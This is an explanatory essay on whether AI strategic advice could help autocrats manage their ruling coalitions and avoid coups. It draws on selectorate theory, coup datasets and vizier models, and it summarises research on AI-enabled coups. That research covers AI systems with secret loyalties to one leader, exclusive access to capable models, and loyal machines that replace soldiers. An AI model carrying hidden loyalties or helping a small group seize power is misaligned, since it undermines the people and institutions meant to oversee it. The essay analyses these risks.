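# Could strategic AI advice help autocrats manage coalitions and survive?

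## How autocrats lose power and what strategic advice to them means

An autocrat is a ruler whose people cannot vote him out in a free election. But he cannot govern alone. He needs others to command the troops, collect taxes, run the ministries and arrest the opposition, and anyone who does these things for him could do them for another ruler. Political thinkers have long studied how autocrats keep and lose the loyalty of such people, and the subject is now a large one in political science.

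Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, can offer an opinion on nearly any decision. An autocrat could ask one which of his generals might turn against him and what to do about it. Whether the answers would keep him in power longer depends first on how autocrats lose power.

### The people a ruler needs

Much of the vocabulary comes from selectorate theory, which four American political scientists developed around 2000. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone who could in principle belong to the group that keeps a ruler in office. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose loyalty he needs to stay there. If enough of its members defect to a rival and the ruler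 cannot quickly replace them, he loses power.

The selectorate and the winning coalition can differ greatly in size. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole adult population, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could replace any disloyal official. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal adult suffrage, but his winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

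A ruler can reward his coalition with public or private goods. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone. Private goods are money, posts and privileges that go only to members of the winning coalition. The ruler's choice depends on how many people he has to please. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with a leader who has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. Most autocrats have small coalitions, so they reward them with private goods. On this theory, an autocrat who spends the money on good government for everyone takes a risk, because a rival can offer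 his supporters a better deal.

### Why a supporter stays loyal: a worked example

Suppose a ruler shares 100 million a year equally among 100 supporters, so each gets 1 million. A rival asks one of them to change sides. The rival will also need 100 supporters, but once in power he can choose them from the whole selectorate, so the supporter cannot be sure of a place. If the rival chooses at random from a selectorate of 10,000, the supporter has a 1 per cent chance of a place and an expected income of 10,000 a year. If the selectorate has only 200 members, his chance is 50 per cent and his expected income is 500,000.

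Both men receive 1 million today, but by defecting, the supporter in the large selectorate gives up 99 per cent of his expected income, while the one in the small selectorate gives up half. The first is therefore much more loyal, and not because the ruler treats him better. A supporter's loyalty depends on W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The smaller this ratio is, the more a defector stands to lose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the result a norm of loyalty. The rival cannot credibly promise the supporter a permanent place, because he could break the promise as soon as he won. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

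The example makes the ruler more generous than he needs to be. In the full model, the game repeats indefinitely. In each round the ruler names a coalition and an offer, a challenger makes a counter-offer, the selectorate chooses between them, and the winner carries out what he offered for that round. A challenger can therefore credibly offer his backers the whole 100 million for the first year, but nothing definite for the years after that.

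A stripped-down version, with private goods only, gives the lowest payment that keeps a supporter. Write R for the yearly revenue, g for the ruler's yearly payment to each supporter, and δ for the value that a supporter puts on a payment next year relative to the same payment now. Staying loyal is worth g/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth R/W in the first year, and after that a W/S chance of the usual payment in every later year. The supporter stays if

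g ≥ (R/W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S).

With δ at 0.9, the ruler with a selectorate of 10,000 must pay each supporter about 101,000 a year, which leaves him roughly 90 million of the 100 million. With a selectorate of 200, he must pay each supporter about 182,000, which leaves him about 82 million. He still keeps more with the larger selectorate, but the gap is smaller than in the first calculation because the challenger can offer supporters the same large first-year payment in both cases.

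Real autocrats often fall, but in this arithmetic a ruler who knows all the numbers never does, because he pays slightly more than the threshold and keeps the rest. To understand what advice could do for autocrats, we therefore need to look at what the arithmetic leaves out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues deliberately simplify by assuming that all members of the selectorate want the same things and count equally towards a winning coalition, and that the ruler pays all his supporters the same. In practice, the commander of the presidential guard is not interchangeable with a provincial party secretary. The draw for places in a new ruler's coalition is not really random either, since a close friend of the plotter has better odds than a stranger, and the supporter who organises the plot may become ruler himself. Some members of the elite have a regiment, a clan or a fortune of their own that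 they would keep under a new ruler. A defector who backs the losing side may be killed, which makes an autocrat with a small coalition safer than the payments alone would make him.

The theory's main quantities are also hard to define and measure in autocracies. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on how useful the theory is for studying these regimes, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" have a clear meaning where no formal institutions govern the transfer of power. Outsiders can't easily identify the people a dictator needs, and the dictator may not be sure who they are either. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, also dispute the theory's statistical support, arguing that the technique behind its main tests biases the results by leaving out relevant variables. The theory seems more useful as an account of incentives than as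 a formula into which a ruler, or an AI advising him, could put real numbers.

The simple example's largest omission is the people outside the selectorate, who have no power in it but sometimes bring down real governments. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added revolutionary threats to the model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In that version, a leader may respond by restricting freedoms that help people organise or by buying them off with more public goods, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. Their later paper, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), argues that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater danger and become more autocratic when insiders are. A measure that protects a ruler from one group can make him more vulnerable to the other.

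### Insiders and crowds

The political scientist Milan Svolik bases his account of dictatorship in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) on that division. He calls the conflict between the ruler and the excluded majority the problem of authoritarian control, and the conflict between the ruler and the allies he governs with the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Both problems are made worse because no independent authority can hold a dictator and his allies to an agreement, and because any of them may resort to violence in the end.

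Svolik then counted how dictators had actually fallen. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost office by nonconstitutional means, and he could establish the manner of their going in 303 cases:

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
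| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

More than two thirds of these leaders fell to people from their own inner circle, government or security forces. Uprisings and departures under public pressure, the endings people usually picture, together account for only about a fifth of the cases.

This figure is easy to overstate. It leaves out rulers who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so insiders account for less than 68 per cent of all departures. It also doesn't measure the chance that a sitting dictator will fall in a given year. And the categories overlap. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, but Ceaușescu fell when he did because the army, whose support he needed, refused to keep using force against the protesters.

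The danger from insiders also varies widely between rulers. Svolik separates contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. Established autocrats tend to leave office for reasons unconnected with their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Better advice about managing their coalitions would have done little to keep these rulers in power. It could help a contested autocrat more, and perhaps most of all one who is trying to become established. Svolik thinks this transition is rare but possible, because allies who are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed may tolerate a series of power grabs.

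### How many coups there have been

Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal of a dictator by an insider, but most researchers who count coups define the word differently. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) give a commonly used definition of a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. They include failed attempts, and they count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 counts as a coup despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out, but the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 doesn't count, because the Tanzanian army drove him from power in Uganda.

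*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used an updated version of these data, which lists 491 coups and coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and 8 September 2023. Of these, 49.8 per cent succeeded, and close to 92 per cent took place in autocracies. The yearly average fell from 12 in the 1960s to 3 in the 2010s. Another 15 took place from 2020 to 2023, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to the whole dataset.

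The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists far more events, 1,161 from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The longer period explains a little of the difference, and the inclusion of conspiracies explains much more. Without conspiracies, the total drops to 880 and the success rate is 54 per cent, close to Powell and Thyne's.

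The remaining differences are mostly about who can carry out a coup. The Cline Center includes coups by rebels from outside the state and "auto-coups", in which a sitting ruler seizes powers that the law denies him. Powell and Thyne exclude both. When they reviewed 14 earlier lists of coups, they removed 153 cases of rebel or insurgent fighting and 52 seizures of power by the chief executive. The Cline Center later reviewed the events they had discarded and added 66 of them to its own data.

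Conspiracies matter most for advice to rulers because an adviser would have to detect them, but they are also the worst recorded. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments have a motive to invent or exaggerate them, for instance to justify a purge. A list of known conspiracies therefore probably includes some invented ones and omits many real ones. Records of overt attempts are much more reliable. About half of these attempts fail, and nearly all of those failures date from before any ruler could have consulted a language model, so any benefit from AI advice would add to defences that already work about half the time.

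### What counts as strategic advice

Svolik opens his book by asking what threats Bashar al-Asad, an eye doctor by training, should expect when he became president of Syria in July 2000, and how he should deal with them. He answers that the political scientist "is not well equipped to become the new Machiavelli". Research on democracies could offer a politician tips on targeting voters, but knowledge about dictatorships was too fragmentary for comparable advice.

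Strategic advice means judgement on what a ruler should expect from supporters and rivals and what to do about them. It differs from the uses of AI that people usually raise when they worry about dictatorship. Mass surveillance gathers information about what people say and where they go, and propaganda tries to change what they believe. Both mainly serve the problem of control, although a ruler can also tap his ministers' telephones and use what he learns as raw material for advice. Automated force, meaning machines that do the work of soldiers and police, could shrink the winning coalition itself, because a ruler who had it might need fewer officers on his side. Strategic advice, however good, does not shrink the coalition, so the ruler still depends on the same generals the next day.

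Such advice would cover three tasks. One is predicting which supporters might defect, when, and with whom. This is harder in practice than in the worked example, where every supporter had the same threshold and the ruler knew it. Real supporters have different thresholds and good reason to hide them.

The ruler must also choose a response. He may pay a supporter whose loyalty is in doubt more, move him, dismiss him or do nothing. He may also take broader measures, which researchers call coup-proofing, to make a coup less likely to be attempted or to succeed. Each choice has drawbacks. An able subordinate, for example, is more useful but also better placed to betray him, and a dismissal can alarm people who had not considered plotting.

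The remaining task is bargaining over who gets which posts, money and guarantees. Judging correctly what the other side wants can help, but a ruler may struggle to convince anyone of his promises, however cleverly he words them, because no court can hold him to them.

Autocrats can already consult relatives, party veterans, intelligence chiefs and sometimes hired foreigners on these tasks, and they have their own experience of reaching power. The question is therefore whether advice from AI systems would keep them in power longer than their existing advisers alone would, once their rivals and supporters can consult such systems too. If it would, a further question is what the companies that train the models and sell access to them could do about it.

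## The case that AI advice would keep autocrats in power longer

An autocrat who wants to know which of his generals is dangerous has to ask someone, and anyone able to answer well could also use the answer against him. Many rulers therefore prefer advisers who are loyal but not very good. The strongest argument that AI would help autocrats survive is that it might advise them well without becoming a threat to them, an advantage many of their predecessors lacked.

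### Dictators and their viziers

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) formally models the problem with a dictator, the vizier (any close deputy) he appoints, and the enemies who might plot against him. Some of these enemies are dangerous and others have no chance. A competent vizier is better at telling them apart, so the dictator would like to have one. But the vizier can use the same skill to judge when it would be safe to change sides.

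In a simplified version with invented numbers, no plot can succeed without the vizier's help, and 30 per cent of plotters are strong enough to win with it. The vizier's post is worth 2 to him. He gets 10 if he joins a strong plotter and loses 10 if he joins a weak one, because the ruler has him executed. He will therefore join only if he thinks the plotter is more than 60 per cent likely to be strong.

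One vizier might judge a plotter's strength correctly 70 per cent of the time, and another 90 per cent. When the first thinks a plotter is strong, he is right only half the time, because weak plotters are much more common, so he stays loyal. When the second thinks a plotter is strong, he is right 79 per cent of the time, so he joins the plot. As a result, the ruler with the better vizier falls to 27 per cent of plots, while the ruler with the worse one survives them all.

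How much competence a ruler can afford depends on how strong his enemies are. With the same payoffs, the limits are:

| Share of plotters who are strong | Most accurate vizier who stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | right 93% of the time |
| 30% | right 78% of the time |
| 50% | right 60% of the time |

The ruler in the last row can trust only a vizier who is right slightly more than half the time. Egorov and Sonin also conclude from their model that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty. This loyalty–competence trade-off leaves the rulers who most need good advice with the worst advice.

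Threats don't solve the problem because, as Egorov and Sonin point out, a dictator can punish treason only if he survives it. A vizier who could judge plotters perfectly would never join a losing plot, so he would not need to fear execution, however cruel. The ruler could instead match what a plotter offers, but in the example that means paying the perfect judge 10 instead of 2. The vizier would also have to believe the payments would continue after the danger passed.

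In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin himself described the model as a "toy model". Like the simplified atom of school physics, it shows roughly how something works but is a poor tool for precise forecasts, so it shouldn't be used with real numbers.

Other theorists have reached similar conclusions with different models. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) examines what a subordinate could expect if he left the dictator's service. In a model that the political scientist Scott Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the deputy may seize power himself, whereas in Egorov and Sonin's model the threat comes from outside. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes three kinds of ruler that emerge from the model he is developing. A bumbling ruler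 such as Idi Amin keeps no regular right-hand man, because buying off a potential usurper would cost more than the help is worth. Most rulers who appoint one choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very able ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk, can safely rely on a very able deputy, and even he needs luck to find one.

### An adviser that does not want the throne

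None of these models includes an AI adviser, so any conclusion about one is an inference. A competent vizier is dangerous because he has interests of his own. He can take a plotter's money, serve the next ruler or become the next ruler. An AI system might have the competence without those interests. If such a system was right 90 per cent of the time in the example above, it would recognise 90 per cent of the strong plotters, and none of them could bribe it to keep quiet. The trade-off between competence and loyalty would become less severe, especially for weak rulers, who now settle for the poorest advice.

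Gehlbach's version suggests that if advice from an AI system made a ruler more competent, he might also be able to risk appointing more competent people. A ruler like Amin could take on a right-hand man, and one like Stalin could choose someone better than Molotov. This is also an inference, and it depends on the ruler gaining more from the system than his deputies do.

By the model's logic, AI advice protects the ruler if he alone receives it, but may endanger him if it also reaches the people around him. Suppose the ruler in the example keeps his harmless vizier, who is right 70 per cent of the time, and lets him read the AI system's reports. The vizier now knows what a vizier with 90 per cent accuracy would know, so he joins the next plotter who looks strong. The same would happen if he consulted a similar system at home.

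A system without ambitions does not necessarily serve the ruler's interests. A company or a foreign government may have built it, and may be able to read what the ruler types or influence what he is told. A ruler who does not understand the technology would also have to trust the technicians who run it. He may not have considered the motives of all these people, whereas he would know something about a vizier's.

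### Advice as a weapon in a struggle for power

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report focuses more on how a small group could take over a country, including a mature democracy, than on how a sitting autocrat stays in office. It identifies three risk factors: AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have secret loyalties that others cannot detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

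Strategic AI advice would help a leader mostly if he had exclusive access to it. In *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan that when an elected leader dismantles the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela, the struggle usually goes back and forth for years, with courts, legislators and rivals resisting at each step. Davidson argued that a leader would have a large advantage if he could plan his moves with very powerful AI and deny his opponents anything similar. The closest parallel among sitting autocrats is Svolik's contested autocrat who is trying to become established.

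Good judgement can also affect the outcome of a military coup. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers above all want to avoid fighting one another and so tend to side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore prevail over a majority that would have preferred the old ruler, provided each officer believes the others have already accepted the change. Because the outcome depends on what officers believe about one another, a ruler who understood those beliefs better than the plotters did would be harder to overthrow. Plotters who understood them better than the ruler did would also be harder to overthrow once they had taken power.

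Davidson is more cautious about advice than about the other uses of AI. Filan asked him whether a leader could carry out a takeover with exclusive access alone, without AI systems loyal to him throughout the state. Davidson thought this "a lot less clear". He expected such a leader to use the advice mainly to get loyal systems adopted, for instance by asking for a political strategy. Those systems would then do work that now requires the consent of soldiers and officials. Davidson said a leader who could already insist that military robots obey him personally might not need brilliant advice, because the strategy would be obvious.

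Much of the danger in Davidson's account therefore comes from the loyal machines. An autocrat who has excellent advice but still depends on human officers gets only the less certain part of the benefit.

### Future systems and present ones

The large advantage that Davidson describes would come from AI that plans better than any person. In August 2025 he did not think existing systems were close. He was more impressed by their persuasiveness, and mentioned an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI systems argue with Reddit users who had invited others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the systems ranked near the top percentile of human commenters. This is weak evidence about coalition management. Davidson was speaking from memory, and Filan understood that the study would not be published because it had broken the forum's rules. A general who changes sides also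 risks far more than a Reddit user who changes his mind about politics.

Davidson expected AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and a model can learn from the result. A political plan takes months to play out, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. Developers might find ways to extract lessons from history or train models in simulated settings, but he thought this would take longer.

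By late 2026, the part of his forecast about coding and mathematics had come true. AI systems had proved famous conjectures and could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such systems can certainly discuss a cabinet reshuffle intelligently, but their success at tasks with checkable answers does not show how good their political advice is. The superhuman strategist in Davidson's argument is still a prediction.

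Exclusive access to strategically important AI has become slightly more plausible. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and limited it to its own staff, a few customers and selected companies that would use it to strengthen their cyber defences. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, treats this as a sign that a handful of private actors can now decide who gets such AI. However, Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at breaking into computers, and it chose the users itself. An autocrat who wanted such a system would have had to get access from Anthropic or build his own. The post also predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will catch up, in which case exclusive access might not last long enough to keep anyone in power for decades.

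### The dictator's knowledge problem

One attempt to explain how AI might help autocrats survive focuses on the ruler's ignorance. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues object that most economic theories of autocracy look for an equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best reply to the others', and so overlook how little the players know. The selectorate arithmetic, for example, assumes that the ruler knows every supporter's price.

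Félix and colleagues presented a theoretical framework at a conference in October 2024 for how AI might prevent a transition to democracy or the overthrow of a ruler. It combines earlier work on the knowledge problem of dictators with the economist Gordon Tullock's ideas about revolutions. Tullock argued that an ordinary person has little reason to join an uprising, because he would benefit from its success anyway and might be killed if it failed. If AI makes protesters easier to identify, people have even less reason to join.

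The framework is relevant to advice because it deals with knowledge, but the evidence Félix and colleagues cite is not about advice. They note that autocracies are spending more on AI and that its deployment is correlated with less social unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide detailed evidence of this kind from China in *AI-tocracy*. They combined data on AI companies, government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

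This is good evidence that AI can help an autocrat against crowds, but it is little evidence that AI could help him decide which minister to promote. A camera can recognise a protester in a square, but it can't pick out a disloyal general who behaves like a loyal one. Tullock's argument doesn't apply to the general either, because a successful plotter gets a private reward that he wouldn't get if he stayed out of the plot. Insiders, not crowds, removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count.

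### What would have to be true

There is no direct evidence that AI advice would keep autocrats in power longer, so the case for this claim depends on four conditions. The danger must be predictable enough for a ruler to act on a warning. He must have a response that works without alarming other supporters into plotting against him. The AI must offer a warning or a remedy that he doesn't already have from his intelligence chief or his own experience. And he must follow the advice.

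The benefit shrinks quickly if these conditions hold only some of the time. Suppose 100 dictators fell by nonconstitutional means, 68 of them to insiders. If each of the four conditions held in half of those 68 cases, independently of the others, advice would have prevented about 4 of the falls. If each held in nine cases out of ten, it would have prevented about 45. Neither figure is an estimate, and the conditions are probably not independent, since a ruler who has poor advisers may also be one who doesn't listen. But the range explains how people who agree that AI systems are clever can disagree widely about how much their advice would help a dictator.

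The vizier models give the most support to the claim that rulers lack good advice now. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add that the problem can reinforce itself. Repression makes a dictator safer from day to day but raises the stakes of losing power, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions as a result. They have in mind disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation. An able adviser with no ambitions might break this cycle, but in their account of such disasters, better-informed subordinates typically existed and had no chance of stopping the decision. Where that is the problem, the ruler would ignore an AI adviser too.

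## The case that AI advice would change little or make rulers weaker

Some political scientists doubt that autocrats' problem is a lack of advice. They think rulers get into trouble because nobody can predict disloyalty well, or because the people who should act on a warning don't. Others expect AI to weaken rulers by making them depend on whoever builds and runs it. Both groups write mostly about using AI to monitor and govern large populations, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to advice about a few dozen generals, ministers and relatives.

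### The calibration dilemma

A system that looks for disloyal people can only estimate how likely each person is to be disloyal, so someone has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the ruler sets the threshold low, he catches more of his real enemies but also punishes more harmless people, which gives them and their friends a reason to turn against him. Setting it high avoids this but misses some of the plotters.

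The level of suspicion at which a ruler would punish someone depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm him. Let p be the chance that a person is disloyal, C the harm to the ruler from punishing someone loyal, and L the harm from ignoring someone disloyal. The average harm is (1 − p) × C if he punishes a suspect and p × L if he doesn't, so punishment is less harmful to him whenever p is above C/(C + L). If missing a plotter does him nine times as much harm as a wrongful punishment, the threshold is only 10 per cent, and nine out of ten people exactly at it are innocent. This calculation can lead to purges that look paranoid from outside. But C isn't fixed, because each wrongful punishment alarms the people who are left.

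Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better technology won't remove the dilemma. First, real threats are rare, so even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people when it searches a whole population. Second, people adapt. Once they learn which words, journeys or friendships attract attention, they use code, leave their phones at home or meet in person, and the patterns the system relies on no longer reveal threats. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Third, officials distort the data to please their superiors, and the companies that sell the software exaggerate its reliability.

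Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the Health Code that China used during the pandemic. It reduced each person's infection risk to green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at the restrictions grew until demonstrations broke out across the country that November, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing from very tight to suddenly loose control "threshold whiplash".

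The example shows that a rigid threshold can help cause the unrest a government fears. It is weaker evidence about a ruler's survival, because the system was designed to find infections and the Chinese leadership stayed in power.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats will always exist, but their argument overlooks that a ruler can benefit from a better trade-off. Suppose he depends on 40 people, four of whom would join a plot. His intelligence chief names 15 suspects, including three of the four. A better adviser names seven, again including three of the four. The ruler would still miss one plotter, but he would suspect four loyal people instead of 12. Whether AI could bring about such an improvement depends on how predictable disloyalty is, which we can't infer from the existence of a trade-off.

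### From crowds to generals

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein, 2026) lists scale, speed and efficiency as the advantages that AI gives authoritarian leaders. None of these matters much for advice on a coalition of 40 people, whose files a ruler could read himself in a week. He also avoids the worst problem of scale, because a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms across a whole country but only a few in a group this small. Each of his false alarms is more dangerous, though, because a wrongly suspected division commander has troops to use against him and a wrongly suspected shopkeeper does not.

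Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm his identity, but they think it is much less reliable at picking unknown people out of millions. Advising a ruler about his elite is different from confirming identities. He already knows every name, and needs to predict what, for example, his defence minister will do if somebody offers him a better post.

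Adaptation is probably a bigger obstacle among the elite than among ordinary citizens, who have to work out by trial and error what a surveillance system detects. A minister may have approved the system's budget, and he is already careful about what he says in front of colleagues.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fear makes data less useful for training AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that tested AI censorship with Chinese data. The AI was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had been, because frightened people had left less useful information for it to learn from. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people show what they really think, and more data did not easily fix it.

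This applies only partly to language models. A model's general knowledge of coups and court politics comes from books and newspapers all over the world, which one ruler's repression hardly affects. But facts about the ruler's own generals have to come from his own files, and the generals have spent their careers keeping anything revealing out of them. The model could therefore have a lot of information about coups and almost none about a particular general.

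A reputation for having a brilliant AI adviser might also protect an autocrat, even if the adviser was mediocre, but only until his generals saw through it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people behave as if the state were watching them all the time because they believe it could be. Belief in the adviser's foresight might deter generals from plotting in a similar way, and it could help the ruler during a coup, when officers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. But generals who watched a colleague plot for a year without being noticed would conclude that the adviser was not so perceptive. The ruler, meanwhile, would have mistaken their pretended loyalty for real loyalty.

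Advice about insiders may also change little because insiders may no longer be the main danger. According to the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, whose argument Democracy Digest summarises, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since. They think mass protest is now the biggest threat to the typical dictatorship, and that digital tools help rulers counter it. If so, Svolik's count, which ends in 2008, may overstate how much a ruler today would gain from managing his coalition better. The longer lifespans don't show that technology was the cause, though, because coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, and that alone would make dictatorships last longer. A dictatorship can also survive a coup that replaces the dictator, so its lifespan doesn't show how long any one ruler kept power.

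### The last mile

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that AI gives autocrats great powers of surveillance, but they still need people to enforce their decisions. Those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran's experience, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe it, fits this view well. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived through extreme violence, because enough armed men obeyed it. Its forces used live ammunition and had help from foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

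Advice is even harder to carry out against members of the winning coalition than against protesters. Police who break up a demonstration usually face strangers, but an officer sent to arrest a general may have served under him, and will wonder whether he himself is next. If the general has loyal troops, ordering his arrest may start the coup it was supposed to prevent. Even a correct warning then helps the ruler very little, and he might have been better off without it.

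Advice can still be useful despite this problem. A ruler can respond to a supporter whose loyalty is in doubt without sending anyone to arrest him, for instance by paying him more. A good adviser might also reduce the ruler's uncertainty about who would obey an order. Lian's point is strongest where the ruler has nobody reliable left, because advice can't supply loyal officers.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries that AI will let illiberal leaders identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians could not observe everything they did or thought. Governments now collect more data on their staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. The worry may well be justified for a ministry with 20,000 clerks, each of whom the leader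 can dismiss without risk, but it is less clear that it applies to the few people he can't easily do without, who are the ones who remove dictators.

### Watching subordinates or replacing them

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains the most developed argument that AI could weaken autocrats, which Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They accept that autocrats have a great deal to gain from AI. Rulers face a trade-off between loyalty and competence in their subordinates, and AI seems to offer two ways to escape it. A ruler could use AI to monitor his subordinates more closely, or he could replace them with machines.

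Monitoring software appeals to rulers because it doesn't need informants, who have interests of their own. It can detect changes in an official's spending or meeting schedule. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. He suggests it was probably too effective. The bureaucrats it monitored put pressure on the authorities, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019.

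Zero Trust supports both Nagawa's claim that machines can catch officials out and Lian's claim that catching them isn't enough. Selectorate theory suggests a reason for the resistance. If a ruler buys loyalty with private goods, much of what an auditor would call corruption is in effect the supporters' pay, and they lose income when a system stops it. But Zero Trust looked for theft and favouritism, which leave traces in bank accounts and property registers, while a general who is still deciding whether to stay loyal leaves no such record. It also covered thousands of local officials, so it is closer to mass surveillance than to advice about an inner circle.

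Replacing subordinates with machines would solve the problem more completely, since it would leave no one in those jobs to betray the ruler. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the RT network, has since said that some of its presenters don't exist, and noted with satisfaction that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Gunitsky also cites a Russian minister who said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and a plan announced by the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates to hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years.

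The Emirati plan is a statement of intent, and running half of a government's operations is very different from replacing half of a winning coalition. Agents that process permits and payments would replace clerks, few of whom could overthrow a ruler. Strategic advice is closer to monitoring supporters than to replacing them, the two escapes that Gunitsky and Schneier describe.

### The new praetorians

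Gunitsky and Schneier think both escapes create a new dependence. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't judge whether those engineers are working honestly. A dictator who wanted to free himself from unreliable people would end up relying on a smaller group whose work he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that was meant to protect emperors but later sold the throne.

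The engineers' power would come from controlling which reports reach the ruler and in what form. They could also change which threats the system flags without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky illustrates this with the 2023 mutiny in which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow. Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening, but a future ruler might depend on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebel could then delay the alerts by a few hours.

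Like the competent vizier, an engineer who reads the system's warnings learns which plotters are worth joining. He is also hard to replace, since few people could take over such a system at short notice, and selectorate theory implies that the ruler must therefore give him more to keep him loyal.

Gunitsky cites Russia's treatment of its technology workers as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. After many of them began to flee in February 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received full waivers. Gunitsky thinks a regime has to keep all its engineers because it can't know in advance which ones it will need. But banks, telephone networks and arms factories need programmers too, so the Kremlin would have had reason to keep them even without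 a surveillance system. Gunitsky gives no example of engineers who helped to bring down a ruler, and because engineers, unlike the praetorians, are unarmed, they would need an armed ally to do so.

Rulers have always depended on intelligence chiefs who could delay a warning or leave a name off a list, so depending on AI engineers who could do the same is not entirely new. AI makes a ruler weaker only if the engineers are harder to watch or replace than the spies whose work they take over.

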